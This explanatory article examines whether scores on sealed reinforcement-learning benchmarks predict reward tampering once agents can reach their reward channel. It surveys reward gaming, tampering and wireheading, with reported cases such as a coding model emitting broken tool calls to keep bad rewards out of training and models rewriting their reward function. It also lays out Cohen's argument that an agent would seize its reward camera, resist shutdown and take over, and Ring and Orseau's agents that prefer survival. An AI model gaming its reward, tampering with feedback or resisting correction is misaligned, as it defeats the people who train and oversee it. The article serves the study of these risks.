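# Whether reinforcement learning benchmarks predict reward tampering in deployment

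## What a benchmark measures when the agent cannot reach its reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The score, or reward, stands in for what the designers want done, but an agent can score highly without doing it. One way to do this is reward tampering, where the agent raises its score by interfering with whatever computes or delivers it. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing a test might delete the test instead of repairing the faulty code.

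Researchers mostly compare RL methods by their scores on shared benchmark tasks. In most of these tasks, the agent cannot tamper with its reward because none of its actions can alter the scoring process. An agent that works in a company's codebase, or talks with the person who rates it, can often alter how it is scored. People disagree about whether higher scores on benchmarks where tampering is impossible help predict behaviour where it is possible, partly because they mean different things by "better algorithm", "tampering" and "deployment".

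### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning problems are usually formalized as Markov decision processes, or MDPs. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook, gives a standard explanation. An MDP divides the world into the agent, which chooses actions, and the environment, which is everything else. At each time step t, the agent receives a state Sₜ, which describes the situation, and picks an action Aₜ. One step later, the environment returns a reward Rₜ₊₁, which is a single number, and a new state Sₜ₊₁. A function p(s′, r | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ with reward r after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything about the past that matters for the future.

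The agent's goal is a large return, which in a task that divides into episodes (one game, one trip through a maze, one bug to fix) is the sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. The agent can therefore sometimes increase its return by giving up reward now for more later. It picks an action in each state by a rule called a policy, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy as rewards come in.

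In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. It can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3. Searching brings in more cans than waiting but drains the battery, so the best policy may well be to search when the battery is high and recharge when it is low.

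The same terms apply to a language model. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward is often a single number assigned when the response is complete.

### What counts as a better algorithm

An advance in RL usually means a higher return, or the same return from less experience (sample efficiency). The gain may come from exploration (finding the states where the reward is), credit assignment (working out which actions led to it) or planning (looking ahead with a model of the environment).

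*Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare and far apart, is a traditional test of exploration. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) used a search program that runs many copies of the game in parallel, each taking mostly random actions. When a copy loses a life, the program overwrites it with the state of the current best copy, which is the one with the highest score so far. Ties go to the copy whose situation is least like those already visited. A later phase trains a policy with ordinary RL, starting it near the end of a successful run and gradually moving the starting point earlier. These policies averaged 196,312 points, compared with 43,791 for Go-Explore, the previous best method without special knowledge of the game. On *Pitfall!*, where rewards are even sparser, the new policies averaged 101,972, compared with roughly 16,000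 for the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

The current examples of credit assignment come from language models. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and an automatic verifier marks each one right or wrong. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two responses out of eight are right, each right one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then uses that same advantage to make every token in the response more or less likely, including tokens that had nothing to do with the outcome.

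*Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) refines this by weighting each token's update separately. The method shows the model one of its own verified solutions and measures how far this shifts the model's prediction at each token. A token with a shift of size D gets the weight D / (D + c), where c is typically the 75th percentile of the shifts in the batch. A token whose prediction barely moves gets almost no weight, and one at the 75th percentile gets a weight of one half. The verifier's mark still determines the direction of every update, and the weighting changes only its strength. Across five benchmarks (the mathematics competitions AIME 2024 and 2025, the programming test LiveCodeBench, and the agent tasks AppWorld and WebShop), the method beat GRPO by 8.1% on average.

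In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used an automated search to discover a learning rule, and they suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of RL algorithms. According to the paper notes *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule beat hand-designed rules on Atari games and generalized to benchmarks not used in its discovery, including ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack. This is a reason to take benchmark results seriously, but the rule was discovered and tested only on games, and in all of them the game program computes the score.

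### The secure-feedback assumption

Mhammedi and Cohan's appendix contains an example. *Pitfall!* ends after twenty minutes, which gets in the way of a long search, so during the search the researchers reset the clock at every step by writing directly into the simulated console's memory (byte 88 holds the minutes and byte 89 the seconds). The game keeps its score in the same memory, so the researchers could have written in a million points just as easily. The agent could not, because its only actions are the eighteen things a player can do with an Atari joystick and button, and none of them lets it write directly to memory.

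The textbook definition of the RL problem includes this separation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the reward computation as part of the environment because it defines the task and so "must be beyond [the agent's] ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may know exactly how the reward is computed, but it has no control over that computation.

In *REALab*, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "secure-feedback assumption" for the assumption that the reward the agent observes always matches the true reward. The assumption covers the whole reward channel, which is the path by which a judgement of the agent's behaviour is computed, stored and delivered to the agent or to its training process. The observed reward is the number that comes out of this channel, and the true reward is the number that would have come out without interference.

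A benchmark is non-embedded if the agent cannot tamper with its reward. This condition can fail even in a game. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player execute arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score. Some coding benchmarks have also had graders that the agent could tamper with.

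The word "embedded" comes from a wider discussion in the theory of agents. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, who acts in real life. Alexei sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, and nothing in the game can alter him. Emmy, however, is part of her environment. The paper draws several difficulties from this, and the only one that matters much for the reward channel is that Emmy has no well-defined input and output channels. An embedded agent, in this sense, is part of the world it acts on, so its actions can reach its own reward channel, memory or code.

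Kumar and colleagues give the reward side of this a formal model, the corrupt-feedback MDP. It starts from an ordinary MDP with a true reward function r. At each step the agent takes an action and can also send a query K to whoever or whatever provides feedback. The provider's honest answer is the true feedback D. What reaches the agent is

observed feedback = c(S, K, D)

where c is the corruption function and S is the state of the world after the agent has acted. In plain RL the query is simply the action the agent took, and D is the reward for it.

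Tampering is possible because c depends on the state S. The agent cannot change c itself, which is fixed by the environment, but it can bring about a state in which c returns something other than D. The secure-feedback assumption is that c returns D unchanged in every state the agent can reach, which reduces the model to an ordinary MDP.

Kumar and colleagues then score the agent by its true return, the sum of r(S, A) over the episode, which the agent never observes. This matters more than it might seem to. In an ordinary benchmark one number both trains the agent and grades it, and nobody has to ask whether the trainer's number and the examiner's number agree. In a corrupt-feedback MDP they are separate quantities, and an agent can do very well on one while doing badly on the other. (REALab itself is a simulated world built along these lines, where the distance between two blocks encodes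 the reward and the agent can push the blocks.)

### Gaming, tampering and wireheading

An agent can also collect reward for the wrong thing without tampering, and the literature uses inconsistent terms for these behaviors. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) lists "reward hacking", "reward gaming" and "specification gaming" as names for exploiting a badly specified objective, and "wireheading" and "reward tampering" as names for directly manipulating the reward channel. Other writers use "reward hacking" for both. The most workable arrangement is to keep "reward hacking" as the umbrella term and divide cases by whether the reward channel stays intact.

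In May 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described a kind of coding task in which somebody deletes a feature from a working codebase, the agent has to re-implement it, and the project's tests supply the reward. Suppose the reward also includes a bonus for code that scores as simple on a complexity metric.

Reward gaming means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in what the reward measures, without tampering with the reward channel. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reports a case at Cursor in which models learn to split code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric favours them. The metric runs exactly as its designers wrote it, but they specified the wrong thing to measure.

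Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward. An agent that edits a project's tests until its broken feature passes has tampered, because the tests no longer return the results they would have returned without the edits.

Wireheading is the most direct form of tampering. The agent changes the reward program or overwrites its output, for instance by replacing the function that counts passed tests with one that always returns the maximum. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which language models trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks rewrote their own reward function in fewer than 1% of cases, without having been trained to do so.

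Usage of "wireheading" also varies. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) applies the term to any manipulation of the measurement process, while the forum post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* reserves it for tampering with the signal that enters the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register. The difference mostly disappears in the formal model. Kumar and colleagues point out that altering the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting its output at every step, if the agent observes the same numbers.

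Gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart in practice. Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor's training pipeline originally discarded any example containing an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file, say, or run a command). Its model Composer learned to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept the bad reward out of training. This looks like tampering, because the broken calls determined whether a reward reached training at all. It could also be called gaming, because the pipeline applied its rules as written and the model exploited them. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts reward hacking by whether the flaw lies in the reward signal or in an under-constrained environment, and calls that boundary fuzzy for a similar reason, since the reward signal and the environment jointly specify the task.

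The definition also does not require a motive. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to keep its feedback mechanism working. They can, however, measure the gap between the value written to the channel and the value read from it.

An agent that explores well can reveal something about gaming on a sealed benchmark, but no agent can reveal tampering there, because it cannot reach the reward function or the reward signal. *Clarifying wireheading terminology* observes that gaming occurs in both embedded and non-embedded settings, whereas changing the reward function or signal is a problem only for embedded agents. Mhammedi and Cohan encountered gaming on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where their search found a previously undocumented bug. An agent carrying a key jumps from a rope toward a certain platform, loses the key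 and collects a reward. The key in the first room reappears after a while, so the agent can fetch it and repeat the trick forever. This was gaming rather than tampering, because the score counter worked correctly throughout. The researchers wrote a detector for the manoeuvre and had the search treat it as a death.

### A lever that does nothing, until it does

In a simple example, an episode has ten steps, and honest work earns a reward of 1 per step. At the first step, the agent may pull a lever instead of working. In the benchmark, the lever does nothing, so pulling it wastes a step and limits the total reward to 9. In deployment, a pull succeeds with probability p, after which the reward channel reads 10 at each of the nine remaining steps, whatever the agent does. A failed pull ends the episode with no reward.

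| What the agent does | Return in the benchmark | Expected observed return in deployment | Expected true return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for all ten steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pulls, then works | 9 | 90p | 9p |
| Pulls, then idles | 0 | 90p | 0 |

Pulling has the higher observed return when 90p exceeds 10, so when p is above 1/9, or about 11%. It never has the higher true return, because even a pull that is certain to succeed leaves at most 9. In the notation of the corrupt-feedback MDP, D is 1 for a step of honest work and 0 for idling. In the benchmark, c always returns D, while in deployment it returns D until a pull succeeds and 10 afterwards.

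Two agents could both score a perfect 10 in the benchmark for different reasons. One picks whatever action it expects to bring the most observed reward. It leaves the dummy lever alone because pulling it loses a point, but it would pull a live lever as soon as it learned that p was above 1/9. The other has learned to keep working and ignores levers whatever the value of p. Their benchmark records are identical, and a longer or harder benchmark would not distinguish them if it also kept the reward out of reach.

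### Two kinds of deployment

"Deployment" covers two arrangements that are easy to run together.

In some deployments, the learning algorithm keeps updating while the agent is in use. Everitt and colleagues model this case because the actions that optimize the reward then take place in the same world that computes it. Cursor's real-time RL is a commercial example. The company serves a version of Composer to its users, turns their reactions into reward signals, adjusts the model's weights, checks for regressions and ships the new version, as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the model can learn to exploit every point where parts of this system connect, but they add that cheating is less likely to succeed with real users than with a simulated score.

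In the other arrangement, training is over and the policy runs with fixed weights. Mhammedi and Cohan measured their final Atari scores this way, running the best checkpoint from training for 500 episodes.

The lever behaves very differently in the two. Let p be one half, so that a pull brings 45 on average and honest work brings 10. A learner that tries the lever once in a hundred episodes will sooner or later see 90 on the score, and its update rule will then make pulling more likely. A fixed policy with the same one-in-a-hundred habit will go on pulling once in a hundred episodes forever, however large the payoff, because nothing carries the payoff back into its weights. (Fixed weights do not mean fixed behaviour, though. A language model that reads a description of the lever in its prompt can respond to it without any update at all.)

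An agent that learns only from data gathered before it acts is an intermediate case. Kumar and colleagues note that such an agent may have few or no opportunities to tamper. They also expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data, learning and acting, which gives the agent those opportunities again. Cursor's five-hour cycle follows this pattern.

### Ability, opportunity and propensity

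The question is what to expect from an agent that can reach its reward, given its score on a benchmark where it could not. An answer must distinguish ability (whether the agent could tamper successfully if asked), opportunity (whether anything it can do in deployment reaches the reward channel) and propensity (how often it tampers when it has the opportunity and nobody has asked it to).

In the lever example, the agent has an opportunity to tamper when the lever is live. Ability includes working out what the lever does, and it may also raise p if a more skilled agent bungles fewer pulls. Propensity is the share of episodes in which the agent pulls the lever. The three are not fully independent. Kumar and colleagues argue that a more capable agent will find tampering easier and will more readily recognize when it is worthwhile. They also expect more ways of influencing feedback to become viable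 as systems become more adept. Still, an agent can have a lot of any one of the three and little of another.

Theory alone can establish whether an agent has an incentive to tamper. Everitt and colleagues say an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward. If the lever is live and p is above 1/9, pulling it meets that condition in expectation. How often a trained system acts on such an incentive is an empirical question, and much of the experimental evidence bears on it only indirectly. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) notes that in most earlier work, exploiting the channel was already optimal under the reward, so the open question was whether agents would find the exploit. Those experiments mainly tested the agents' ability to find it.

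A benchmark score is plausibly some evidence of ability, since a program that explores and plans well in one place may well do so in another. It is poor evidence of opportunity, which depends largely on the deployment's setup. Whether it predicts propensity is harder to tell. Suppose researchers gave a range of agents the same live lever, with the same p, and asked none of them to pull it. The benchmark would usefully predict propensity if the agents' earlier scores helped forecast which of them would pull the lever more often.

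## The view that stronger optimizers will tamper once they can

Some researchers expect any agent that is good enough at getting reward to eventually tamper with it, because tampering is often the best way to get reward. They argue that this requires no malfunction, since the designers asked for a program that increases a number, and a strong enough program will find that the number comes from a physical device within its reach. Researchers first made this argument about idealized agents, including one that no computer could run.

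### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect reward maximizer. At each step it sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ). It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward up to some horizon, averaged over all these programs. Since this would take unlimited computing power, AIXI is mainly useful as a limiting case, where any remaining failure is one that more intelligence will not fix.

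According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalized a similar idea by placing a "delusion box" between the agent and the world. At every step, the agent submits an ordinary action and a small program. The box runs the program on the world's observation, and the agent sees only the output. The initial program leaves observations unchanged. The agent can therefore write the corruption function itself, whereas in the corrupt-feedback model described earlier it can only steer the world into states where the feedback is wrong.

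Ring and Orseau gave the box to four agents that were all built on the same idealized optimizer but differed in what they maximized and how they weighed the future.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward that arrives with its observations | Yes. It sets the reward to 1, the maximum, at every step |
| Goal-seeker | Observing that a goal has come true, the sooner the better | Yes, once faking the observations takes fewer steps than reaching the goal |
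| Prediction-seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes. It feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeker | The number of possible worlds it can rule out | Not consistently. Its own fabrications teach it nothing about the world behind the box |

They also calculated how sure the reinforcement learner has to be that the box exists. Call that probability P, and let r̄ be the average reward the agent expects if it leaves a real box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes a perfect reward of 1 if there is no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

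P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

The agent needs to be about 67% sure if honest behaviour yields 0.5 on average, and 91% sure if it yields 0.9, so an agent that does well honestly has more to lose by gambling on the box. However, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be that sure.

The knowledge-seeker is as strong an optimizer as the other three agents but mostly leaves the box alone, which is evidence against the view that strength alone produces tampering. Tampering comes from combining strength with a target that the agent receives through its own inputs, such as reward.

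In the second half of the paper, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. An agent that has fixed its reward at 1 can then lose that reward only if its code is changed. In the special case that Ring and Orseau work through, the best behaviour for the reinforcement learner is identical to that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The reinforcement learner is also well placed to survive, because it can overwrite its reward and keep observing everything else, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to replace their view of the world with a fake one.

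### Partially embedded agents in simulation

In its usual form, AIXI cannot affect its own parts. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) changed this step by step. They let the agent's actions affect the reward signal, the program that computes it, the observations, the process that generates the observations and finally the agent's beliefs, and worked out in each case whether the agent would gain by interfering. The agent also gains by falsifying its observations if the reward program reads those observations, as a real one usually must, but not if the program reads the true state of the world.

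They then ran four of these cases in AIXIjs, a simulation platform that approximates AIXI with Monte Carlo tree search. This planning method samples possible futures and concentrates on the promising ones. The agent searched a grid between 7 and 20 squares on a side for a dispenser that sometimes gave a reward. The grid contained a blue tile that interfered with the agent's inputs or its reward program. In one version, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number JavaScript can safely handle, about 10¹⁶. In another, it made every square look like a dispenser.

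The agents used the tile in all four versions, but not on every run. With limited computing power they sometimes missed the opportunity, but they wireheaded consistently once Majha and colleagues set the planner's horizon high enough. This is what one would expect if the view were right, but the evidence is thin. The paper gives no tampering rates for different horizons, and the agent knew the whole layout from the start except for the dispenser. A reward of 10¹⁶ will also attract almost any planner that notices it, so finding the tile was the only hard part.

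### An argument from ambiguous reward

These agents maximize the reward signal because their designers defined them that way. In their 2022 article *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne tried to show how an agent could learn the same behaviour. Cohen explained the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defended each premise in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

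The argument starts with a magic box whose screen always correctly shows how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the screen, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Because the box measures exactly what people care about, the agent has no flaw in the measure to exploit and could cheat only by tampering.

The agent has to learn where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit its experience equally well. One is that the reward equals the number on the box (Cohen calls this the distal model). The other is that the reward equals the number the camera sees (the proximal model). As long as nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, no past data can separate them. The argument then needs six premises:

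1. The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognizes when information is worth paying for.
3. It has no overwhelming initial bias against the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two hypotheses against each other is cheap.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some way of taking lasting control of the camera's input probably exists.
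6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

The first four premises imply that the agent will run an experiment. It will put a piece of paper with a number on it in front of the camera to see whether its reward follows the paper or the box. The reward will follow the paper, because people wired the equipment that way. This rules out the box hypothesis as an account of the agent's reward, and from then on the agent will base its plans on what the camera sees.

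An agent that plans far ahead should test even hypotheses that it thinks are probably wrong. Suppose honest work yields a reward of 0.6 per step, the test takes one step and yields nothing, and controlling the camera would yield 1 per step afterwards. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis probability q and has T steps left, testing has the higher expected reward when 0.4 × q × (T − 1) is greater than 0.6. With five steps left, q has to be above 37.5%, but with a thousand it only has to be above about 0.15%.

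The last two premises make the discovery dangerous. An agent gains little by briefly showing the camera a 1 if people notice and switch it off the next day. Cohen told Hear This Idea that the same applies to an agent that merely edits the memory cell holding its reward. To collect the maximum for a very long time, the agent also has to stop anyone from interfering. It never has a reason to stop adding protection, because a pure maximizer would use more resources even to raise its chance of lasting success from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. Cohen concludes that such an agent would take over the world if it could.

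### Which premises critics reject

The most common objection is that the agent may not care about reward. The best-known version is Alex Turner's post *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. If reward only shaped the agent during training, the agent may never form hypotheses about where reward comes from, in which case the argument does not apply.

Cohen's reply is about agents that must work out what counts as success while they act. For example, an agent might get fifty attempts at an unfamiliar video game, then fifty at another, and so on. To do well, it must treat the score as evidence about what it should do, test ideas about what raises the score, and act on the best one. Cohen argues that this amounts to deliberately optimizing reward, and that an agent that has learned this strategy in new games would at least consider it elsewhere.

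The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but the second half is a guess about generalization. An agent that gets its task in words and sees no running score has less need for the strategy and might not use it.

Critics also cite people as a counterexample, since people do not devote their lives to maximizing dopamine. Cohen answers that people are not pure reinforcement learners, because many of their desires are innate (his example is sexual attraction, which people feel before any rewarding experience of it). He addressed the related comparison with evolution on Hear This Idea, saying that evolution learns only from lives actually lived and has had little time to adapt to sperm banks, whereas a learning system with a model of the world can train on situations it has only imagined.

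Cohen acknowledges that the premise about initial bias is weaker than it looks. For a program that has only ever played chess, the hypothesis that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the hypothesis that a computer on Earth is simulating the game and giving reward when it records a win. The program would never test the second hypothesis. Cohen thinks an economically useful agent is different because it already needs a detailed model of computers, cameras and people, so the camera hypothesis adds little complexity. One interviewer suggested covering the camera a few times in training and telling the agent that those rewards do not count. Cohen replied that the agent could adopt a slightly longer hypothesis, in which reward is whatever the camera sees unless somebody has pressed the "does not count" button. He thought it worth studying whether designers could extend this approach far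 enough to rule out the camera hypothesis.

An agent that has only run in sealed games is in the same position as the chess program. By Cohen's own account, the argument probably fails in that setting, so the agent's benchmark record doesn't show whether the argument would hold in an office full of computers.

The other premises also have exceptions. Cohen designed a theoretical agent that violates the planning premise. It judges each plan by the worst outcome that any plausible model predicts, which discourages it from trying anything new. Keeping an agent's policy close to imitation of humans might have a similar effect. A very short horizon makes the test not worth running, as in the five-step case above. An agent locked in a sealed room with its operator until the episode ends may have no way to take control of anything outside.

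Cohen's essay assigns deliberately optimistic probabilities to these doubts. It gives a 40% chance that the planning premise fails for at least 40% of dangerously advanced agents whose makers take no steps to avoid the problem, but only a 10% chance that all of those agents violate at least one premise. These probabilities are one author's judgements, and someone who finds the video-game reply unconvincing would choose very different ones.

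### The prediction that capability raises tampering

Two of the DeepMind papers introduced earlier predict a trend without relying on takeover or on six premises. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2021 that most RL agents of the time lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and that tampering problems may become "increasingly common" as computing power and algorithms improve. The relevant abilities include planning and predicting the results of hypothetical actions in new and complex environments. They do not insist that an agent needs sophisticated causal reasoning to tamper, because competence often comes before understanding.

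Kumar and colleagues similarly expect tampering to become more likely as capability grows "unless agent designs directly attempt to avoid tampering incentives". They also explain how greater capability can make tampering easier even if the reward channel stays the same. A robot that chooses individual motor movements would need a long, unlikely sequence to reach the machine that stores its score. An agent that chooses between high-level actions, each of which sets off a long routine, might get there with a single choice.

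They also think tampering depends on how far the task overlaps with the feedback. An agent that moves boxes in a warehouse can do its whole job without influencing its supervisor, but one whose job is to talk to the supervisor can't, and may tamper by accident. They expect tampering to be more attractive if it has large and lasting effects, such as permanently replacing a rating system, than if it only slightly shifts the average rating for a day. These are predictions, since neither paper reports training increasingly capable agents to see whether tampering increased.

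### How a smooth improvement can cause a sudden change

In the lever example, honest work earns 10 points and a pull earns an expected 90p, so an agent that maximizes observed reward should switch to pulling once p exceeds 1/9 (about 0.11).

Suppose a successful pull requires the agent to get ten small things right in a row, each with the same independent probability s. Then p = s¹⁰. The table shows one agent as it slowly becomes more reliable.

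| Reliability on each small thing (s) | Chance the pull works (p) | Expected observed return from pulling | Best action for observed reward | Score in the benchmark | Expected true return in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.1 | Work | 10 | 10 |
| 70% | 0.028 | 2.5 | Work | 10 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.107 | 9.7 | Work | 10 | 10 |
| 81% | 0.122 | 10.9 | Pull | 10 | 1.1 at most |
| 90% | 0.349 | 31.4 | Pull | 10 | 3.1 at most |

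Between 50% and 80%, the pull becomes about a hundred times more likely to work, but the agent still never pulls. At 81%, it always pulls. The observed return then rises only from 10 to 10.9, while the true return falls by almost 90%. The benchmark score stays at 10 throughout.

A harder benchmark with no ceiling might measure the improvement in reliability, but it still could not show where the threshold is, because that depends on the deployment. For instance, suppose a failed pull only wastes a step instead of ending the episode. Pulling is then the better choice when 90p + 9(1 − p) is greater than 10, or p is above 1/81 (about 1.2%). The same agent with the same benchmark score would start pulling at a reliability of about 64% instead of 80%.

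A higher benchmark score can even mean that an agent has less reason to tamper. An agent that earns only half a point per step from honest work makes 5 points in an episode, so it should try tampering once p exceeds 5/90, or about 5.6%. The more skilled agent should wait until p exceeds 11%. Ring and Orseau's formula has the same feature, with r̄ in place of the honest score. A better algorithm therefore makes honest work more rewarding but may also make tampering more likely to succeed, and a sealed benchmark directly measures only the first effect.

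Cohen's position on partial tampering resembles the lever with the harsh penalty. On Hear This Idea, he doubted that moderately advanced agents would cause smaller disasters, because an agent that acts suspiciously before it can defend itself gets switched off, which reduces its long-term reward. If he is right, there may be few small incidents to serve as a warning. But his argument assumes that people notice the behavior and react strongly. Where the penalty for a failed attempt is mild, the calculation above suggests that weak agents would try tampering too.

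The jump is also this sharp only for a strict maximizer. Many RL agents choose actions at random, favouring those with higher expected returns. Under a standard rule, softmax with a temperature of 1, the agent would pull the lever 27% of the time at p = 0.10 and 69% of the time at p = 0.12. At a temperature of 0.1, which favours higher returns much more strongly, those figures would be less than 0.01% and more than 99.9%. A company running thousands of agents against thousands of slightly different levers would probably see a gradual rise in pulls, even if each agent switched abruptly.

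### Learners, planners and fixed policies

The view applies most directly to a planner, which uses a model of the world to estimate an action's value before trying it. Once its model contains the lever and its estimate of p passes the threshold, the planner will pull it, even if it has never tampered before. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that it won't tamper later. A planner that overestimates p will pull the lever too early.

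A continuing learner without such a model has to find a lever worth pulling by exploring before it can learn to keep pulling it. If p is only 0.05, nineteen pulls in twenty earn nothing, and the learner will normally learn to stop. Benchmark results could be of some use here, because better exploration should help a learner find a worthwhile lever sooner, and better credit assignment should help it learn from fewer successes. Benchmarks try to measure both abilities, but these affect how quickly the learner would start pulling the lever regularly, not whether the lever is worth pulling. Everitt and colleagues, whose model covers this kind of learner, expect many of their results to apply in some form to systems that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

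A fixed policy is the hardest case for the view. In an appendix, Cohen's essay considers an agent that knows it no longer sees its reward. The agent has no reason to put paper in front of the camera as a test, because it could not observe the result. If it is rational, it should maximize a weighted average of the two hypotheses. With the magic box, that means holding a 1 up to the camera, guarding it, and spending vast resources on making the world better.

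The same reasoning applies to the lever. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the hypothesis that the observed number is what counts, and the rest to the hypothesis that only honest work counts. Pulling the lever and then working is worth 90p on the first hypothesis and 9p on the second, so it beats honest work when p(9 + 81w) is greater than 10. If the lever is certain to work, a weight of just over 1.2% is enough. The magic box is less sensitive to small weights, because its rewards never exceed 1 and so neither hypothesis can dominate the expected value. Switching off the reward therefore removes the incentive to experiment, but a planner with fixed weights could still tamper as a hedge.

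That conclusion requires a policy that plans and represents its reward in some form. Even people who make the argument do not think great skill at another kind of task is enough. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that a very advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. If a fixed policy does not plan and has no representation of where its reward came from, the argument does not predict whether it will pull the lever, which depends on the habits it learned in training.

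## The view that being trained by reward does not make an agent want it

A fixed policy acts on the habits it learned in training, so its behavior depends largely on what kind of habits reward produces. Turner's *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) holds that reward strengthens whatever computation came just before it. An agent can therefore become very good at earning reward without reward becoming its goal.

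Under Turner's definition, an agent wants reward, and so is a reward optimizer, if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can have only one. Such a coding agent would rather get a perfect score on broken code than write working code that nobody scores.

### What one update does

Turner's argument is mainly about policy-gradient methods, a family that includes GRPO. These methods adjust the policy's weights in whatever direction raises the expected return. Write θ for the weights, π_θ(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, and τ for a complete episode with return G(τ). The expected return, summed over all possible episodes, is

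J(θ) = Σ P_θ(τ) G(τ)

Changing the weights changes how likely each episode is, but not what it earns, so the gradient (the direction of steepest increase) acts only on P_θ. Because ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient is the average of G(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ). The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's choices and the environment's responses. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they don't contain θ. This leaves

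∇J(θ) = E[ G · Σₜ ∇log π_θ(Aₜ | Sₜ) ]

In practice, the algorithm runs some episodes and changes the weights by

Δθ = α (G − b) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(Aₜ | Sₜ)

where α is a small step size and b is a baseline, usually the average return, which reduces noise. Each ∇log π term is the direction that makes the action just taken more likely.

The reward enters the formula only as a multiplier, and the formula includes no information about where that number came from. A high return strengthens whatever produced the action, whether that was a rule such as "put litter in the bin" or a habit of following forecasts of reward. Turner argues that such forecasts must already exist and influence actions before reward can strengthen that habit.

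In the lever benchmark, a single weight θ can set the chance of pulling at the first step, π = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). Then ∇log π is 1 − π for a pull and −π for work. A pull returns 9 and work returns 10. The average update is

α [ 9π(1 − π) − 10π(1 − π) ] = −απ(1 − π)

Training therefore discourages pulling, but only slightly, and the effect fades as pulls become rare. The average push is −0.25α if the agent pulls in half of its episodes and about −0.01α if it pulls in one of a hundred. Reducing the pull rate from 1% to 0.1% takes roughly eight times as much training as reducing it from 50% to 1%, and raises the average score only from 9.99 to 9.999.

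If no episode in a batch contains a pull, pulling receives no direct update at all. Every episode returns 10, the baseline is also 10, and the weights stay where they are. (In a large network, updates for other actions can still shift the chance of a pull in either direction, because the actions share weights.)

A fixed policy with a top score can therefore have practically no tendency to tamper. It could also have a strong tendency to pull levers that look different from the dummy, since training never covered such levers.

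### Why Turner expects other goals to come first

Some textbook theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will converge on the policy with the highest return. Turner replies that these guarantees assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself. In the lever benchmark, even an agent that explored everything would find only a dummy lever.

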